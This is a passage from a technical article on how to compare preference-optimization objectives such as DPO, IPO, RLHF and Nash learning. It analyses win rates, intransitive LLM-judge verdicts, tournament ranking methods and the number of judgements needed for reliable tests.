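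B beats R, R beats A and A beats B, even though all nine responses have fixed scores on one scale. The cycle exists only between the models, and it arises because every win counts the same, whatever its margin. A's 2 gets as much credit for beating B's 1 as A's 9 does.

At a sampling temperature of 0, a consistent judge cannot produce a cycle on a single prompt, but it can when results are combined across prompts. If the rows in the earlier table of accuracy, brevity and tone were three prompts instead of three attributes, A would beat B on two of the three prompts, B would beat R on two, and R would beat A on two. A would score 33% against R and B would score 67%, yet A would win 67% of its direct comparisons with B.

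### Which model is better

In the example with three possible responses, the answer depends on what somebody wants the model for.

For someone choosing between A and B who will show each user one response, A is the better choice because the judge would pick its response more often. For someone who already runs R and wants to replace it, B is better because users will compare the new responses with the ones they are used to. If the size of an improvement matters as well as how often it occurs, the comparison should use mean quality, which is the same for all three models. Win rates don't measure size, so changing A's best response from 9 to 90 would raise its mean to 32 without changing any win rate. A user who generates many responses and keeps the best should choose A, whose best response scores 9. Someone who mainly wants to avoid bad answers should keep R, whose worst response scores 3.

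The example with two halves of a prompt set is similar. A wins the direct comparison, but replacing R with A would make responses worse on the second half of the prompts, where A loses to R three times out of four. B improves on R on both halves. If the two kinds of prompt can be told apart, the best choice is to send the first kind to A and the second to B, which would score 77.5% against R.

A claim that one objective outperforms another is about A and B, so W(A, B) is the right measure of it. A paper that shows only a lead in scores against the starting model should report the result as such a lead, since the examples above show that a model can have one and still lose the direct comparison.

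### How often verdicts conflict

Invented numbers can show that a reversal is possible, but finding out whether it is common requires real judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used the stored responses of 20 models to AlpacaEval's prompts. The models ranged from Vicuna-13B, which wins about 7% of the time against the benchmark's usual reference, to Yi-Large, which wins 57.5%. GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair of models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged four selected trios as a check on whether the choice of judge mattered.

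Xu and colleagues showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the probabilities it assigned to each response across the four runs. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. For each prompt and each trio of models, they then checked whether the three verdicts fitted any ranking. No ranking fits a full cycle, and by their definition none fits milder conflicts such as A beating B and B beating C while A only ties with C.

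They chose the four trios by how far apart the models' AlpacaEval win rates were. The columns headed "cycles only" abolish the tie band, so that every preference above 50% counts as a win:

| Trio, with AlpacaEval win rates | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Mistral-7B (15%) | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
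| GPT-4o (51%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Claude 3 Sonnet (26%) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Yi-34B (30%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Mistral-7B (15%) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Claude 3 Sonnet (26%), GPT-4-0314 (22%) | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, conflicts were about twice as common in the closest trio as in the most spread-out one. Full cycles occurred on 23 of the 805 prompts in the closest trio, compared with 2 in the most spread-out one. When Xu and colleagues repeated the calculation for every trio of the 20 models, conflicts were again most common where the win rates were nearly equal.

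Comparisons of training objectives are usually close: two models trained from one checkpoint on the same preference pairs often score within a few points of each other. If the reference is a much stronger model, the closest match in the table is the second row, where two models are similar and the third is far ahead. If the reference is the starting model, all three may be close, as in the last row. The models in Xu's trios came from different developers. Two models that share a starting checkpoint probably write more similar text, which would make more of the judge's decisions close.

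Almost all of the conflicts occurred on prompts where the judge showed order bias. In the closest trio, the order of the responses changed none of GPT-4 Turbo's three preferences on 217 prompts, and the verdicts conflicted on just one of them. On the other 588 prompts, at least one preference flipped with the order, and the verdicts conflicted on 67. Xu and colleagues argue that order bias is not the only cause, since some conflict remains without it, and suggest that the judge's implicit criteria can behave like rock-paper-scissors when responses are close. For this trio and this judging prompt, the evidence for that argument is one prompt out of 217. Order bias may not have caused the other conflicts either, because verdicts that flip with the order are usually close calls, and close calls would produce both the flips and the conflicts.

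Averaging GPT-4 Turbo's preferences over both orders of each pair reduced its conflicts by 17% to 44%, compared with showing each pair in one random order. The reduction was smallest in the closest trio, where it was most needed. Changing the judge's instructions helped even less. When GPT-4 Turbo had to explain its reasoning before choosing, its preferences depended less on order, but the number of conflicting prompts in the closest trio rose from 68 to 153. Giving it a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each response, without requiring an explanation, lowered the number only from 68 to 64.

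GPT-3.5 Turbo's much worse figures mostly reflect ties. Response order affected at least one of its preferences on over 96% of prompts, so averaging across orders left many preferences close to 50%. Without the tie band, its conflicts almost disappear, and in two of the trios it produced fewer cycles than the better judge. Xu and colleagues attribute this to other biases that do not depend on order, such as favoring longer answers. A judge that always picked the longer response would be perfectly consistent, but its rankings would measure only length.

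### From single prompts to whole models

A benchmark score averages hundreds of prompts, so conflicts on a few per cent of them may cancel out. They largely did for Xu and colleagues, who averaged both orders and found no full cycle among the 20 models overall.

A cycle did appear with a single call per prompt and the responses in random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. In the full data, the ratings of these three models lie within 12 Elo points of each other. (Elo is Bradley-Terry strength on the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning.) A 12-point lead corresponds to a win rate below 52%, so noise alone can produce a cycle among these models.

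Smaller departures from Bradley-Terry remained after averaging. As a contestant, GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Using GPT-4o as the reference would have identified the right winner but underestimated its lead by 4 points. An error of that size could reverse the result of a contest where the true lead was 2 points.

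Scores against a reference can reverse the order of two models even when the head-to-head results contain no cycles. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time, A beats the reference R 60% of the time, and B beats R 62% of the time. The head-to-head results rank A first, then B, then R, but the scores against R put B ahead of A. A reversal produces a cycle only when one model beats R and the other loses to it, so a search for cycles will miss reversals where both models beat R or both lose to it.

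Xu and colleagues looked for these reversals by using each of the 20 models as the reference in turn, which gave 20 rankings. Only four of the 20 models (20%) held the same position in every ranking. On average, 61% of the models kept their position between any two rankings. Xu and colleagues conclude that rankings against a fixed reference are inconsistent and unreliable.

That is a harsh reading of the second figure, because two neighbours trading places count as two models that moved. 39% of 20 models is about eight, so four such swaps would be enough to produce the figure. Some neighbours would swap even with a perfectly transitive judge, because the scores contain sampling noise and several of the models were almost level. So the result gives little reason to doubt that scoring against a fixed reference can separate GPT-4o from Mistral-7B. It gives much more reason to doubt a ranking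 of two models that differ by a point or two, and many papers on preference optimisation report differences of about that size.

### Round-robin and Swiss tournaments

Xu and colleagues propose replacing the fixed reference with a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other. They fit Bradley-Terry strengths to all the results at once and rank the models by strength. They count wins by adding up the judge's probabilities, so a 70% preference counts as 0.7 of a win. This matched human rankings slightly better than counting whole wins.

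For the human ranking they used Chatbot Arena's September 2024 leaderboard, in the version that corrects for style. The table gives two correlations with it, both equal to 100% when the rankings are identical. Kendall's correlation is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so it converts directly into a count of disagreements:

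| Ranking | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the opposite order to the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round robin, length-controlled | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

The tournament improves the ranking with or without length control, but length control improves it far more. With length control, replacing the single reference with 19 opponents corrects the order of a net four of the 190 model pairs. Adding length control to the AlpacaEval ranking corrects 18. Yi-34B ranked 7th on raw AlpacaEval scores, 14th after length control, and 17th in the human ranking. The judge's length bias contributed more to its high raw rank than the choice of opponent did.

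A full tournament needs many more judgements than a fixed reference, so Xu and colleagues also designed a cheaper one called SWIM, for Swiss-wise iterative matchmaking. It borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar records, and from binary search. Models enter one at a time:

1. The new model plays a randomly chosen model from those already ranked, on every prompt.
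2. A Bradley-Terry fit to all the results so far gives it a provisional strength.
3. It then plays the ranked model whose strength is closest to its own, among those it has not yet met, and the fit runs again.
4. This repeats until the number of opponents reaches the base-2 logarithm of the number of ranked models, rounded up.

A new model added to a list of 20 is therefore compared with five models instead of 20. To test the method, Xu and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of the models at each subset size and compared the resulting rankings with the human one. SWIM did almost exactly as well as the full round robin, and both beat AlpacaEval at every size. They ran this test without length control.

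SWIM compares models of similar strength, where the ranking is most uncertain and a fixed reference is least reliable. If a DPO model and a SimPO model of similar strength were both included, SWIM would probably compare them directly.

However, a tournament averages conflicting preferences without making them consistent. When every model plays every other equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks the models by their total wins. In the example with qualities 2, 4, 9 and 1, 6, 8 and 3, 5, 7, each model wins 5/9 of the time against one opponent and 4/9 against the other, so the tournament declares a three-way tie even though A beats B 5/9 of the time. A tournament rank describes how a model does against all the other models, and it can change when models are added or removed. For a claim about two objectives, the relevant result is the match between them.

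### Consistency within a run and between runs

Researchers disagree about how serious these conflicts are. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes cycles as a pervasive problem when language models compare texts, and *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls intransitivity a central challenge for ranking models. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that the usual statistics make judges look worse than they are.

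Six small judges, from the GPT-5.4, Ministral 3 and Gemma 3 families, compared texts that people had already rated: 200 school reading passages and 200 student essays. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that flipped counted as a tie. Full cycles, in which a judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, made up 0.0% of all trios, to one decimal place, for every judge on both sets of texts. In nearly all the violations of transitivity, the judge could not separate A from B or B from C but did prefer A to C. This is hardly an inconsistency, since two differences too small for a judge to detect can add up to one it can detect.

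The number of transitivity violations was also a poor guide to how well a judge's ranking matched the human one. Gemma-3-4B's verdicts were intransitive on 27% of trios of reading passages, compared with about 11% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their rankings correlated with the teachers' at 0.68 and 0.69. Over all 12 combinations of judge and text set, intransitivity correlated at −0.61 with ranking accuracy, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With only 12 points, a moderate effect is still possible. Only the steadiness of a judge's verdicts on pairs that people had rated far apart clearly tracked accuracy, with a correlation of 0.90.

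The reasoning behind this is sound for a ranking of 200 varied texts. Under Bradley-Terry, a wrong verdict on a close pair barely changes the ranking, because the two texts belong next to each other anyway. But a comparison of two objectives ranks only two items, which are usually close, and the only possible error is to put them in the wrong order. Brocai and Becker themselves expect close pairs to matter more for leaderboards of similar models.

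A judge can also be consistent within one evaluation but give a different ranking in the next, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) treats these two kinds of consistency as separate properties. A method that shuffles the candidates at random and bases every comparison on that order never produces a cycle, but its ranking changes with each run. The reverse is also possible, since a method with a fixed set of contradictory verdicts produces many cycles but gives the same ranking every time.

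For consistency within a run they count cycles. If T is the number of trios that form a cycle and T_max is the largest number possible for that many items, the coefficient of consistency is

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

A ζ of 1 means no cycles. If a judge chooses at random for every pair, a quarter of all trios form cycles on average, and ζ is near 0 for a long list. To measure agreement between runs, Pokharel and colleagues run the whole procedure twice and compute Kendall's correlation, τ, between the two rankings.

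The items in their study were people's cases, not model responses. Three judges with seven or eight billion parameters decided which of two households seeking homeless services was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first. There were three sets of households and one of patients, with between 325 and 698 cases each, and the judges compared a random 40% of the possible pairs. These are the results for the 698 families:

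| Judge | ζ within a run | Trios that form a cycle | τ between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.87 | 3.4% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.82 | 4.6% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 5.2% | 0.93 |

Qwen contradicted itself most often but produced the most repeatable ranking. Llama had the highest ζ on all four sets and Qwen had the highest τ, and Pokharel and colleagues take this as evidence that neither measure can replace the other. The results on the families support this well, but on two of the other sets Qwen's lead in τ over the runner-up is about 0.001, which is too small to count.

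Pokharel and colleagues also draw a conclusion that their data don't support. In a version of Bradley-Terry where the items' strengths are evenly spaced and each new item extends the range, the share of trios that form cycles falls towards zero as the list grows. They found that the share stayed constant as they added cases, and inferred that the judges' errors do not follow Bradley-Terry. But they made the shorter lists by drawing cases at random from the full one. A random trio from a random subset is a random trio from the whole set, so the expected share of cycles is the same at every length, whatever rule the judge follows.

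Their way of diagnosing a poor result carries over to a comparison of objectives. They advise collecting more comparisons when a judge's verdicts are consistent within a run but the ranking changes between runs. They expect no amount of extra data to help when the verdicts themselves form many cycles. For two trained models, A and B, and a reference R, the equivalent is to repeat the scoring against R and run one direct test of A against B. If B scores higher in one repetition and A in the next, the evaluation is too small. If B scores higher against R every time but A still wins the direct test, adding prompts of the same kind will only confirm both results.

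## Training objectives that are themselves defined by a comparison

Some training objectives are defined by comparing the trained model with other models. IPO's derivation begins with the trained model's win rate over one fixed model, while the goal of Nash learning is a model that no opponent beats more than half the time. Scoring against a fixed reference resembles IPO's goal, and direct comparisons with many models resemble that of Nash learning, so the choice of evaluation can favour one objective before training begins.

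### A fixed opponent

Some model, or mixture of models, wrote the responses in the preference data. Call it π_opp. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues started from the goal

$$\max_\pi\; W(\pi,\pi_{\text{opp}}) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here W is the win rate according to whoever labelled the training pairs. The opponent model, π_opp, can differ from the training reference π_ref and the scoring reference R, though one starting model often serves as all three.

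IPO's goal, the average preference probability, belongs to a family whose other members apply an increasing function to each probability before averaging. If that function is the log-odds and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the result is the goal of RLHF and DPO. The opponent then adds only a constant, so it doesn't affect which model is best, whereas under IPO it can. The two goals also weight improvements differently. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 73% adds about one unit of log-odds, as does raising it from 95% to 98%, but the first change adds 23 points to the win rate and the second adds 3.

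Let w(y) be the probability that response y beats a random response from π_opp. The model that achieves IPO's goal is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,w(y)/\tau}$$

so for any two responses the gap h between their log-ratios should equal (w(y) − w(y′))/τ. Nobody knows w(y), but a verdict on y against one response from π_opp is a noisy measurement of it. The loss therefore pulls h towards 1/τ if y won and towards 0 if it lost. Counting every pair in both orders gives

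$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(h-\tfrac{1}{\tau}\right)^2 + h^2\right] = \left(h-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \text{constant}$$

which is where IPO's finite target of 1/(2τ) comes from.

The derivation holds only if both responses in a pair are independent draws from π_opp. Pairing the best of five responses with the worst, as Meng and colleagues did for some of their SimPO experiments, breaks that condition. IPO training on such pairs no longer optimizes exactly for a win rate over the model that generated the responses.

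### An opponent that adapts

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the fixed opponent with the most damaging one:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'}\; W(\pi,\pi')$$

For each candidate model π, the inner minimum is its score against the opponent that does best against it. The outer maximum picks the candidate for which this score is highest. Every model scores 50% against itself, so no candidate can guarantee more than 50%, and von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some candidate guarantees exactly 50%. This candidate, which may be a random mixture of responses, is a Nash equilibrium because if both players use it, neither gains by switching.

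Adding a KL penalty for both players gives

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'}\; W(\pi,\pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This game has a unique equilibrium π*, but the guarantee is weaker:

$$W(\pi^*,\pi') \ge \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

An opponent no further from the training reference than π* cannot beat π* more than half the time. An opponent that is further away may win more often, but its win rate exceeds one half by at most τ times the extra distance.

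Munos and colleagues motivate the equilibrium with an example of three groups of people who disagree. The first group always prefers y₂ to y₁, the second y₁ to y₃, and the third y₃ to y₂, and each group is indifferent about the other comparisons. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, a reward model gives y₁ the highest reward, and a policy trained with RLHF without a penalty produces only y₁. If the first group is slightly larger, the policy produces only y₂. The Nash solution gives each response a probability near one third, and these probabilities change smoothly with the sizes of the groups.

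Their training algorithm is called Nash-MD, after a technique known as mirror descent. The current model writes one response to a prompt and an alternative model writes another. A separately trained preference model estimates the probability that the current model's response is better, and reinforcement learning uses that probability as the reward, less the KL penalty. The alternative model is a blend,

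$$\pi' \propto \pi^{\,1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\lambda}$$

The opponent is always the starting model when λ = 1 and the model itself when λ = 0. Training in the second case, called self-play, may cycle instead of converging when preferences are cyclic. Munos and colleagues prove that a simplified version, which stores the probability of every response in a table, converges to the equilibrium. The version for language models only approximates it.

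Changing the source of the data can turn one kind of objective into the other. If the current model generates new preference pairs throughout training, π_opp changes with it. Munos and colleagues note that IPO used this way approximates the Nash equilibrium by self-play.

### How the scoring design can favour one of them

Suppose one prompt has three possible answers. Answer x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each 90% of the time.

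| Model | Against always y | Against always z | Against always x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Always y | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Always z | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Even mixture of x, y and z | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the opponent in training always answers y, maximising the win rate against it produces a model that always answers x, while Nash learning produces an even mixture of x, y and z. Against a reference that always answers y, the first model scores 90% and the Nash model scores 50%. Yet the two models tie in a direct comparison, because x scores 90% against y, 10% against z and 50% against itself, which averages to 50% against the mixture. A model that always answers z scores only 10% against the reference but beats the model that always answers x 90% of the time.

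Suppose training has no penalty and reaches the exact optimum, and the judge has the same preferences as the training labels. Then no model can outscore the fixed-opponent model against its training opponent, and no model can win more than 50% of head-to-head comparisons with the Nash model. So neither of these two models can lose to the other on the test that matches its own training objective. On AlpacaEval, where the reference is GPT-4 Turbo, neither objective usually has this advantage.

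A KL penalty narrows the gap. If the training reference only ever answered y, any other answer would carry an infinite penalty and neither model could move. Suppose instead that the starting model answers y 80% of the time and x and z 10% each, and that it serves as training opponent, training reference and scoring reference. The optimal models are then:

| τ | Fixed-opponent model: x / y / z | Score against starting model | Nash model: x / y / z | Score against starting model |
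|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 78.0% | 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 67.1% / 32.6% / 0.2% | 68.7% | 42.6% / 41.6% / 15.8% | 57.5% |
| 1 | 13.1% / 79.4% / 7.5% | 51.6% | 13.4% / 78.8% / 7.8% | 51.6% |

At τ = 1 both models stay so close to the starting model that no practical evaluation could tell them apart. At τ = 0.1 the fixed-opponent model leads by 11 points on the reference score and wins the direct comparison with 53.4%. It can win because it has moved further from the training reference (a KL divergence of 0.98, against 0.42 for the Nash model), and the Nash guarantee does not rule out a loss to a more distant opponent. So a direct test favours the Nash model only if the two models are about equally far from the training reference, or if the penalty is small.

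The conflict depends on the cycle. *Preference learning made easy* proves that under the Bradley-Terry model, always writing the response with the greatest strength gives the highest win rate over every opponent. Without a penalty, Nash learning and maximising the win rate over any fixed opponent would then lead to equally good models.

### Losses that aim at a win rate and losses that do not

The same paper, by Zhang and Ranganath, groups preference-learning methods by whether they maximise a win rate directly. RLHF does if Bradley-Terry holds, because its average reward is then an average of log-odds. Nash learning also does, against an opponent that changes during training. The objective IPO starts from does too, but the IPO loss does not, because it fits gaps between log-ratios on stored pairs of responses. DPO and supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses also do not maximise a win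 rate directly.

Zhang and Ranganath claim two advantages for maximising a win rate directly. The first, which they call win rate-correspondence, is that any improvement in the objective also improves the win rate. The second, win rate-consistency, is that the model that maximises the objective also has the highest possible win rate. With a KL penalty, both properties hold in a modified form. An improvement in the objective then means a higher win rate or a smaller divergence from the training reference, and the best model has the highest win rate among models that diverge no further from that reference than it does.

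DPO keeps the modified form of consistency but lacks correspondence. Its loss can improve while the win rate gets worse, as an invented example shows. A starting model writes response a 30% of the time, b 30% and c 40%. The judge always prefers a to b and b to c, but the training data contain only the pair of a and b. If an update changes the probabilities to 20%, 5% and 75%, a becomes four times as probable as b, so with β = 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. With τ = 0.1 the IPO loss also falls, from 25 to 13. But the model now writes c, the worst response, much more often, and its win rate over the starting model is 35%.

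*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes a related criticism of IPO, that its loss controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities without keeping either probability close to its value under the training reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' proof that the loss has a single best solution assumes that the pairs cover every response the training reference could generate, but a finite dataset covers very few of them.

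Generating new pairs during training would add responses like c to the data. According to Zhang and Ranganath, this would not fully restore the correspondence between lower loss and more wins, because the DPO loss measures how well the model's probabilities predict verdicts, and a model can get better at predicting verdicts without winning more often.

Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses lacks both properties. If the starting model wrote both responses in every pair, perfect imitation of the preferred ones has a win rate over the starting model of

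$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}\,[\,w(y)\,]$$

where w(y) is now measured against the starting model. If all its responses are equally good, the variance is zero and the method gains nothing. If the starting model writes many different responses and the judge ranks them strictly, w(y) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12, and the win rate is 67%. This is the same as picking the better of two responses. More data cannot raise that ceiling, though a stricter filter can.

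### What happened in the experiments

Zhang and Ranganath tested whether these properties help in practice. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b, a small open language model, on OpenAssistant conversations and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. For each dataset, they trained a judge model and used it both to relabel the preference pairs and to score the finished models against the starting model, so the training labels and the evaluation reflected the same preferences.

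They ran direct win-rate optimisation in 36 settings per dataset. The settings combined three functions of the preference probability, four penalty strengths and three sources of preferences in training: a learned reward model, a learned preference model, or the judge itself. Each cell below gives the lowest and highest win rate over the starting model across the four penalties:

| Function and source of preferences | Helpful and harmless | OpenAssistant |
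|---|---|---|
| Plain win rate, judge itself | 45.1–68.4% | 52.1–66.7% |
| Logarithm, judge itself | 35.0–52.7% | 56.1–60.2% |
| Log-odds, judge itself | 42.0–55.1% | 44.3–53.7% |
| Log-odds, learned reward model (RLHF) | 54.6–70.5% | 58.5–66.7% |

The top row should be the easiest case for the theory because the model was tested against the same fixed opponent it was trained to beat, and the judge that supplied its training reward also scored the test. At one penalty strength, it still lost to the starting model on the helpful and harmless dialogues. Nine of the 24 settings that used the judge itself in training produced a model worse than the starting model.

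RLHF, with its imperfect reward model, beat the corresponding log-odds version with the perfect judge in all eight comparisons. The other versions compared each new response with a single random response from the starting model. RLHF left out that second response because it adds only a constant under Bradley-Terry, which may have made RLHF's reward less noisy. RLHF still fell well short of the win rate its own objective predicted. Supervised fine-tuning matched its prediction, as did DPO with a stronger penalty.

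No function of the preference probability won consistently. The training loss predicted the test win rate (p = 0.00008), but the penalty strength and the source of preferences did not detectably predict it. Some connection was expected, since the loss in these runs is itself a form of win rate. The result mainly shows that the runs differed more in how well they optimised their objective than in which objective they used. Zhang and Ranganath rank RLHF above DPO and DPO above supervised fine-tuning in theory, but they reverse the order for ease of optimisation, so a better objective can lose its advantage because it is harder to train.

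These experiments used one small model and an automatic judge, and none of them compared two trained models directly.

### The Nash-learning matrix

Munos and colleagues did compare their models directly. They trained 13 models to summarise Reddit posts, all from one fine-tuned starting model, and had Google's PaLM 2 Large judge every pairing, including those with the starting model. Each of the resulting win rates rests on 2,000 samples, with a 95% margin of at most 2.3 points. A selection shows the main pattern:

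| Model | Against starting model | Against RLHF | Against Nash-MD, λ = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – | 40.2% |
| Nash-MD, λ = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 47.0% |
| Self-play, λ = 0 | 98.3% | 48.9% | 40.8% |
| Nash-MD, λ = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | – |
| Nash-MD, λ = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Fixed opponent, λ = 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% | 16.3% |

Nash-MD with λ = 0.125 won every direct comparison, but five other trained models scored higher against the starting model. RLHF had the highest of these scores, yet lost to Nash-MD by almost 20 points when the two were compared directly. If only the scores against the starting model had been reported, RLHF would have appeared to be the best method, though its 0.8-point lead is barely larger than the noise.

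The matrix contains no clear cycle, although the reversal resembles the x, y, z example. Four models, including RLHF and self-play, scored within about one percentage point of 50% against one another. Apart from small inconsistencies among those four, all the direct results fit a single ranking. The handling of cyclic preferences therefore cannot explain Nash-MD's advantage over these models.

The fixed-opponent model was trained specifically to beat the starting model, yet it scored lower against the starting model than any other trained model did. Munos and colleagues suggest that it overfitted, learning to exploit the preference model's errors on comparisons with that one opponent. Their second matrix fits this explanation poorly. It uses the preference model from training, on which an overfitted model should score well, but the fixed-opponent model again scores lowest against the starting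 model, at 93.3%. Weak optimisation is at least as plausible an explanation. Once nearly every response beats the starting model's, good and mediocre responses both earn close to the maximum reward, so training has little signal to distinguish them.

The comparison with RLHF does not isolate the effect of the objective. RLHF used a reward model and a KL penalty of 0.05, while the Nash methods used a slightly more accurate preference model and a penalty of 0.008. Munos and colleagues say they wanted to illustrate their approach, not prove it superior, and that they did not fully tune each method.

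### Should an objective be scored on its own goal?

There is a reasonable case for doing so. A developer who trains a model to improve on y has made no claim about how it compares with z. It also seems unfair to mark down the even mixture for scoring 50% against y, since its purpose was to avoid the 10% that a less cautious model risks scoring against some other opponent.

But if each model is scored only on the goal it was trained for, each can get the highest score on its own test, and the results don't help anyone choose between them. These scores are more useful for checking whether training worked. The fixed-opponent model scored 94.3% on its own goal, lower than the other models did, which suggests a problem in training, whether or not the goal was a good one.

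Users care about accurate summaries and correct answers, whichever loss produced them, and in some settings researchers can measure such goals directly. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (Munos, Piot and colleagues, 2024) extended self-play Nash-MD to multi-turn tasks and tested it in an environment with an explicit reward. The preference-based algorithm performed as well as reinforcement learning trained directly on that reward. This comparison needs no opponent, so it favours neither kind of objective.

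Open-ended chat rarely has such a reward, so a preference judge has to stand in for the user. That judge should also be independent of training. In the summarisation experiment, self-play beat RLHF 74.1% of the time on the preference measure used in training, but only 48.9% of the time when PaLM 2 was the judge. Nash-MD's win rate over RLHF fell from 76.9% to 59.8%. The training measure includes the KL penalty, so the change of judge may not account for the whole difference, but reporting only that measure would have overstated both results.

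The right opponent still depends on how people will use the model. Nash learning suits a company that expects unknown competitors, and such a company should look at the model's worst result against a range of opponents. A researcher who compares two objectives head-to-head should also report how far each model has moved from the training reference, since a model can beat a Nash model just by moving farther.

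## How many judgements each design needs

Comparing two models directly usually takes far fewer judgements than comparing each with a fixed reference. In the simplest case it takes a quarter as many, and the difference grows when the reference is much weaker or much stronger than both models.

### A direct test

Suppose A beats B on 55% of prompts in the long run. In a test of 100 prompts, B will still win the majority about 13% of the time. To plan a larger test, a researcher chooses two probabilities. The significance level, commonly 5%, is the chance of declaring A better when the models are equal. The power, commonly 80%, is the chance of declaring A better when it is better by a stated margin.

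Let n be the number of decisive judgements, meaning those that are not ties. If the models are equal, A's observed win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n, and A passes a one-sided 5% test by exceeding 50% by 1.645 of these. To pass 80% of the time, A's true win rate p must lie a further 0.842 standard errors above that threshold. Adding the two distances and solving for n gives

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\times 0.5+0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

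For p = 0.55 this is 617, which matches the figure in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026). *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses a stricter standard, a two-sided test with 90% power, which requires n of about 2.63/(p − 0.5)².

| True win rate | One-sided test, 80% power | Two-sided test, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
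| 52% | about 3,860 | about 6,570 |
| 55% | 617 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 153 | 263 |
| 70% | 37 | 66 |

Halving the margin over 50% roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed. By the looser standard, a direct test on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts can detect a true win rate of 55.5%, and one on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts can detect 54.4%. If SRPO's 51.1% win rate over IPO is the true rate, confirming it would take about 12,800 judgements. These counts cover only the noise in judging two finished models, and variation between training runs adds more.

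Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate the margin before choosing the size of the full test. In his example, a pilot of 50 gives a 56% win rate, which implies a full test of 731 judgements. But a win rate from 50 judgements has a standard error of 7 points. The true rate could easily be 52%, which would need over 6,500 judgements, or 63%, which would need about 156. A pilot this small can reveal a large margin, but it is too imprecise to determine how many judgements a close contest needs. It is safer to decide in advance what margin would matter and plan the test for that.

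Even unrelated models are sometimes closely matched. Lee examined 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena. In six of them, the win rate was within 10 points of 50%, and detecting the median margin among those six would take about 500 judgements. Lee argues that differences are easier to detect with curated prompts than with Chatbot Arena's open-ended questions, because preferences vary less from prompt to prompt, but his figures only partly support this. On MT-Bench, his example of a curated benchmark, the median margin was 28.5 points, compared with 32.1 on Chatbot Arena. A tenth of the pairs on MT-Bench had margins of 4.7 points or less, while a tenth of those on Chatbot Arena had margins of 8.2 points or less.

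The formula also assumes independent judgements. Sampling ten responses per model on each of 50 prompts produces 500 judgements, but a model that does well on a prompt once will probably do well on it again. If verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, so the 500 judgements give about as much precision as 179 judgements on separate prompts. When new prompts are available, adding them is better than sampling more responses to the same ones.

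### The same comparison through a reference

Now suppose the researcher compares each model only with R. Let A beat R with probability p_A and B beat R with probability p_B on every prompt, and let the two verdicts on a prompt be independent. A prompt is discordant in A's favour with probability p_A(1 − p_B) and in B's favour with probability p_B(1 − p_A). The odds that a discordant prompt favours A are therefore

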